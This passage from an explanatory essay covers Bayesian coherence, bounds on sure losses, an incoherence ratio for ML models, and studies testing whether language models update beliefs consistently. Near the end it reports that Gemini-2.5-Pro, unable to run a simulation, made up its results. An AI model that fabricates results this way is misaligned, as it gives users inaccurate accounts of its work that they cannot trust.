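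This kind of coherence doesn't cover bets on Y and the new data together, so the agent who swapped her forecasts for two matching coins would count as coherent.

### How much a gambler can take

To put a limit on the size of a sure loss, Reason and colleagues require the agent always to have enough money to pay the most she could owe on every contract she has sold. She can't count on what her other contracts might pay her. Let D be the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. The most that the gambler can be certain of taking is then a fraction

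D/(1 + D)

of the agent's wealth.

Suppose the agent has 120 and gives rain a probability of 0.60. She thinks the barometer is as likely to fall as not, and she will move to 0.50 if it falls and to 0.30 if it doesn't. Her later forecasts average 0.40, so D is 0.20. The gambler makes three trades at her prices, much as in Lewis's strategy:

- today he sells her, for 60, a ticket that pays 100 if it rains;
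- today he also buys from her, for 40, a contract that pays 100 times her price for rain tomorrow;
- tomorrow he buys from her, at her new price, another ticket that pays 100 if it rains.

After today's trades she has 120 − 60 + 40 = 100. If the barometer falls, she pays 50 on the contract and receives 50 for the second ticket. If it doesn't, she pays 30 and receives 30. The two tickets on rain cancel, so she ends with 100 in every outcome and has lost 20 of her 120, or 0.20/1.20 = 1/6. The gambler couldn't have raised the stakes, because she might owe 100 on the ticket she sold and has exactly 100 to cover it.

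To see why no other scheme does better, let the agent's starting wealth be 1, and let f be the net payoff of today's contracts on Y. Every trade is fair by her forecasts at the time, so her expected final wealth, averaged over the new data and her updated forecasts, is 1 minus the difference between the value of f under P and its value under Q. If she is certain to lose at least L, this difference must be at least L. It is also at most D times the range of f (its highest value minus its lowest).

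She must be able to cover her bets, which limits this range. Let s be the most she could owe on the contracts on Y that she sold today, so f is never below −s. She must keep s in reserve for these contracts, on top of what she needs for tomorrow's, and she never ends with more than 1 − L. So f is never above 1 − L − s, and its range is at most 1 − L. Therefore L ≤ D(1 − L), which gives L ≤ D/(1 + D). Even if P and Q have no outcomes in common, so that D is 1, the gambler can take at most half her wealth.

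### The incoherence ratio

D is hard to estimate from a limited number of trial updates. Their average will almost never equal P exactly, so even a coherent model will seem to have a D above 0. Reason and colleagues therefore use a different measure, which they can correct for this error.

They write each forecast as a list of numbers. If Y has a few possible values, such as rain and no rain, the numbers are simply their probabilities. For each trial update, they record the change in the list. Let Δ be the average change, and let V be the average squared distance between the individual changes and Δ. The incoherence ratio is

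Ψ = |Δ|²/V.

The numerator measures the predictable movement, and the denominator measures how much the movement varies from one update to the next. In the example, the agent's price for rain changes by −0.10 or −0.30. The average change is −0.20, and each change differs from it by 0.10, so the ratio is 0.20²/0.10² = 4. Including the probability of no rain doubles both squares and leaves the ratio the same. An agent who moved from 0.60 to 0.80 or 0.40 with equal probability would have a ratio of 0.

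The ratio can't be converted into a sure loss. An agent who moves from 0.60 to 0.595 or 0.585 also has a ratio of 4, but her D is only 0.01, so the gambler can take less than 1 per cent of her wealth. Adding random noise to the updates lowers the ratio without changing D. The ratio also depends on the problem. For kernel ridge regression, a standard method, it was 0.008 on one dataset and 0.12 on another, so it can only rank models tested on the same task.

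Reason and colleagues also test whether a model is exactly coherent, with a gambler like Vovk's Sceptic. He starts with a capital of 1 and bets that each trial update will move the forecast in the same direction as the average of the earlier ones. If the model is coherent, the probability that he ever reaches 20 is at most 0.05. A model can pass this test and still be slightly incoherent. One approximate method had a ratio clearly above 0 in all 30 trials, but the gambler reached 20 within 500 updates in only 4 of them.

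### Accurate models and coherent models

Reason and colleagues measured the ratio on eight public datasets. Three involve predicting a number (regression), such as the strength of concrete, and five involve predicting a category (classification), such as whether a borrower is a good credit risk. Each model learned from up to 1,000 rows and then updated on a block a quarter of that size. These are the median ratios for some of the methods.

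| Method | Regression | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Exact conditioning | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Full Laplace approximation | – | 0.004 |
| Logistic regression with best-fitting weights | – | 0.007 |
| TabPFN, two variants | 0.102 and 0.118 | 0.071 and 0.126 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.470 | 0.883 |
| BART | 0.710 | – |
| CatBoost | 0.900 | 0.273 |

An approximately Bayesian method may not be close to coherent. BART (Bayesian additive regression trees) draws sets of decision trees at random from a posterior, to approximate a model that would be exactly coherent. But its median discrepancy is not far below that of CatBoost, a popular tree-building program that is refitted to all the data. Most of BART's incoherence comes from drawing the trees at random. When Reason and colleagues reran it on the original data without adding any, the discrepancy was slightly larger than after an update. Logistic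 regression with a single set of best-fitting weights isn't Bayesian, but it was almost as coherent as the Laplace approximation, which replaces the exact posterior with a normal distribution around those weights.

An accurate model need not be coherent either. TabPFN is a neural network trained on artificial datasets to make forecasts from a whole table at once. One or another of its variants had the lowest log loss on seven of the eight datasets, but on every classification dataset its ratio was at least about ten times that of the full Laplace approximation. On a dataset of vehicle silhouettes, for example, one variant had a log loss of 0.340 and a ratio of 0.142, compared with 0.449 and 0.007 for Laplace. TabPFN's ratios are less certain than the others because it ran on one random split of each dataset instead of ten.

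A controlled experiment with Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over curves, shows the same separation between coherence and accuracy. The approximate versions summarize the data with a limited number of points, and they became more coherent as that number rose from 10 to 24. With 10 points, a version that chose new points at each update had a ratio of 1.16 and one that kept its old points had a ratio of 0.124, but after the update both were equally far from the exact answer. The ratio measures how much present and later forecasts disagree, which doesn't determine how wrong either of them is.

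### What incoherence costs

A researcher who can make only a few more measurements may use a model to choose them. Each possible measurement is scored by how much it is expected to reduce the model's uncertainty about some target. One formula for this score subtracts the expected uncertainty after updating from the uncertainty in the current forecast P. Another subtracts it from the uncertainty in Q, the average of the later forecasts. The two formulas agree if P equals Q. Otherwise they can rank the measurements differently, because Q may vary from one measurement to another while P stays the same.

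Reason and colleagues illustrate this by fitting a straight line to five points. With exact conditioning, both formulas rank measurement A above measurement B, by 0.081 to 0.068 units of information. Under a common approximation that treats the line's slope and height as independent, the formula based on Q still ranks A higher, by 0.045 to 0.014, but the formula based on P ranks B higher, by 0.037 to 0.013.

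The choice of formula can matter a great deal. In a larger experiment, a model with the same kind of approximation chose 100 data points, one at a time. Its average log loss was 0.270 higher with the formula based on P than if exact conditioning had chosen the points, compared with 0.156 higher with random choice and only 0.008 higher with the formula based on Q. But when the data contained little noise, the approximation's estimates of its own uncertainty were badly wrong, and even the formula based on Q did no better than random choice.

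The main experiment used 1,000 simulated classification problems and eight approximate models, each used to choose one of ten batches of data. The two formulas led to different choices in 26 to 80 per cent of decisions, depending on the model, but always to the same choice for an exact Bayesian model. All eight models had a higher average loss with the formula based on P, although it led to the better choice in 37 to 49 per cent of the cases where the choices differed.

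The incoherence ratio predicted how far the two formulas' scores would diverge, with a rank correlation across models that averaged 0.73 within a problem. It didn't predict the size of the loss from a disagreement, where the correlation was 0.01. Across the eight models, the average loss from a disagreement was more closely related to the inaccuracy of the model's forecasts (rank correlation 0.90) than to its incoherence ratio (0.24). Eight models is a small sample, though, and accuracy was a weaker guide to the loss from individual disagreements, with a correlation of 0.21.

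Two of the neural networks had almost the same ratio: 0.0102 for Bayes by backprop and 0.0103 for a transformer called incTNP. For Bayes by backprop, the formulas disagreed on 80 per cent of decisions, with an average loss of 0.030 per disagreement. For incTNP, they disagreed on 26 per cent, with an average loss of 0.0035. The transformer's forecasts had been less than half as far from the truth to begin with.

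The models in these experiments lose, even though no gambler takes part, because two formulas that should give a measurement the same value give it different ones. This is close to Christensen's view of a sure loss as a sign that someone's opinions support conflicting prices. The D/(1 + D) bound gives the amount a gambler could take from such a model, but it doesn't measure how much worse the model's choices of data will be.

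### Language models that read their own answers

A language model's forecasts depend on the text it has just read, so they can change without any retraining. In 2024, Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes asked whether this amounts to Bayesian updating. According to *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the three researchers tested whether language models satisfy the martingale condition on artificial tasks, such as random sequences of yes-or-no results. The models violated it, and they concluded that such models are not Bayesian in general.

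Kim and colleagues ran a similar test on ordinary multiple-choice questions, using two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They told each model to answer the same question over and over, and each answer became part of the text it read before giving the next. They call this prompted predictive resampling. On a common-sense question, Llama's average probabilities for the possible answers drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. If the model first read five answers it had given independently, most of the drift disappeared.

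Steady averages are necessary for the martingale condition but not sufficient, because a rise after some sequences of answers can cancel a fall after others. A second measure comes closer to the full condition. It takes one sequence at a time and compares the model's forecast for the next answer with its average forecast for later ones, so rises and falls after different sequences can't cancel. Kim and colleagues applied this measure only to some of the most likely sequences of up to eight answers.

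They then trained the models to make their early forecasts match their later ones, which reduced the violations and sometimes made the probabilities more realistic. On the common-sense questions, the average gap between Llama's confidence and its success rate was 0.107 when it answered once in the usual way. After the training, the gap was 0.067 when Llama had five earlier answers to read. Without the training, reading the five answers increased the gap to 0.197, even though it reduced the drift.

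As with the drift in simulations from Hill's rule, a gambler can exploit this drift only if the model also posts the same price for its first answer and its tenth.

### Two tests of average behaviour

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for a different fault, the tendency to reason towards an existing opinion. They tested six models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. The questions came from forecasting sites, a forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions, and reviews of scientific papers. Another language model estimated how strongly the reasoning supported a given answer at each step.

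The Martingale Score is the slope of the line that best predicts the change in a belief from its earlier value. Suppose the slope is 0.10, and a model's belief starts at 0.80 on one question and 0.30 on another. On average, the first belief will rise by 0.05 more than the second. Scores were positive in 51 of the 54 set-ups that used step-by-step reasoning, and averaged 0.037 on forecasting questions and 0.103 on questions from the forum. On the forecasting questions, higher scores went with less accurate predictions.

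Random errors in estimating the first belief can't explain the positive scores. If an estimate is too high by chance, the next one will probably be lower, which pushes the slope below 0. But a judge that mistakes longer arguments for greater confidence could produce them.

The score checks only one consequence of the martingale condition, averaged over many questions. A model that raised every belief by 0.10 would have a score of 0, although anyone could predict each change. A positive score doesn't guarantee the gambler a profit either. He can buy tickets on answers the model already favours and expect to sell them back for more on average, but the model's belief in any one answer may fall.

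*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' updates with those implied by the models' own probabilities. The models had not been trained to follow instructions. They came from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Falcon 3 families and had up to about 15 billion parameters. In one example, a speaker says that he prefers to read social observers. How far a model should shift its odds between Jane Austen and William Shakespeare as his favourite author depends on the probabilities it assigns to this remark given each author.

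The correlation between the expected and actual shifts was higher for larger models, reaching 0.74 for the largest. But the actual shifts were too small, with slopes between about 0.30 and 0.48 instead of 1. The correlation doesn't measure this, since it can be perfect even if every shift is half the right size. With a slope of 0.48, evidence that should raise a credence from 0.50 to 0.80 raises it only to about 0.66.

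### Searching for sure losses

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked directly for bets that would exploit Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-2.5-32B. They asked for probabilities of future events and checked whether an event and its negation added up to 1, whether a narrower event ever got a higher probability than a broader one, and whether rewording a question changed the answer. In separate chats, Gemini gave a probability of 0.35 that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026, and 0.88 that it would not. If Gemini bought bets at those prices, a gambler could sell it one on each outcome, each paying 1 if it won, collecting 1.23 and paying out only 1.

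In separate chats, nearly every model broke each of these rules in more than half of the scenarios. When the questions came in the same chat, Gemini broke a rule in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma in one. The separate chats resemble Christensen's two sisters, since the model can't see one chat while answering in the other. The rates were also high partly because Filbry and colleagues counted every discrepancy, however small, and the models' answers were somewhat random. Even asking exactly the same question twice could have produced violations.

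These searches test whether prices at one time meet de Finetti's conditions, not whether the model updates by conditionalizing. To test updating, Filbry and colleagues invented worlds of fictional proteins in which they could calculate the exact posterior. They gave the model the prior, the probabilities of each experimental result and the results so far, and compared its posterior with the correct one. This checks the whole posterior, so errors in different directions can't cancel, but it covers only the results that occurred.

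They tested five open models without step-by-step reasoning: Qwen-2.5-32B, Phi-4, Qwen-3.6-35B and two versions of Gemma 4. All five updated badly. By the end, they gave the true protein a probability more than 30 percentage points lower, on average, than an exact Bayesian who chose her own experiments did. In one example, the correct posteriors for two proteins were 0.967 and 0.033. Gemma-4-31B gave 0.643 and 0.357 without reasoning, but exactly the right numbers when it could reason first.

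A harder version had no exact formula. Gemini-2.5-Pro identified that it needed a simulation, but it couldn't run one and made up the results. It assigned a probability of 0.847 to a protein whose correct probability was about 0.261. When it could write and run code, it gave 0.266.

### When departing from Bayes helps

*LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian*, a study from Apple by Chen, Jörke and colleagues, compares several ways for language models to take in evidence. It checks each result against the posterior over four fixed hypotheses that follows from the model's own stated prior and likelihoods, so it too tests a whole posterior instead of an average. Some methods came close to that posterior, while others followed a rule of thumb that the model had learned. The rules of thumb often did better on practical tasks than exact Bayesian updating, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the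 models' probabilities describe the world poorly.

Suppose a model assigns equal probability to two hypotheses and puts a test's accuracy at 95 per cent, when it is actually 70 per cent. Conditionalizing on a positive result would take the model to 0.95, but a cautious rule of thumb might take it to 0.70, which is correct. A gambler who knew the rule could use Lewis's strategy against the model, because its called-off price today is 0.95 and its price after a positive result will be 0.70. The loss shows that the two prices conflict, and here the earlier one is wrong. If the model conditionalized without correcting its estimate of the test's accuracy, it would avoid the sure loss but make worse predictions.

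Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the software directing language models should be Bayesian, though the models themselves need not be. When several models work together on a program, for example, the software could maintain a probability that the code will pass its tests, update it on each model's messages, and call on another model only if the expected benefit exceeded the cost. One difficulty is that messages from different models may repeat the same evidence.

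Filbry and colleagues doubt that such a strict framework is still necessary. They had three recent open models play a guessing game about animals. The models did about as well when prompted to weigh the possibilities themselves as when a separate program calculated the probabilities for them. The researchers would still keep an explicit record of a model's beliefs between conversations, because a model that starts each conversation afresh has no earlier answers to be consistent with.
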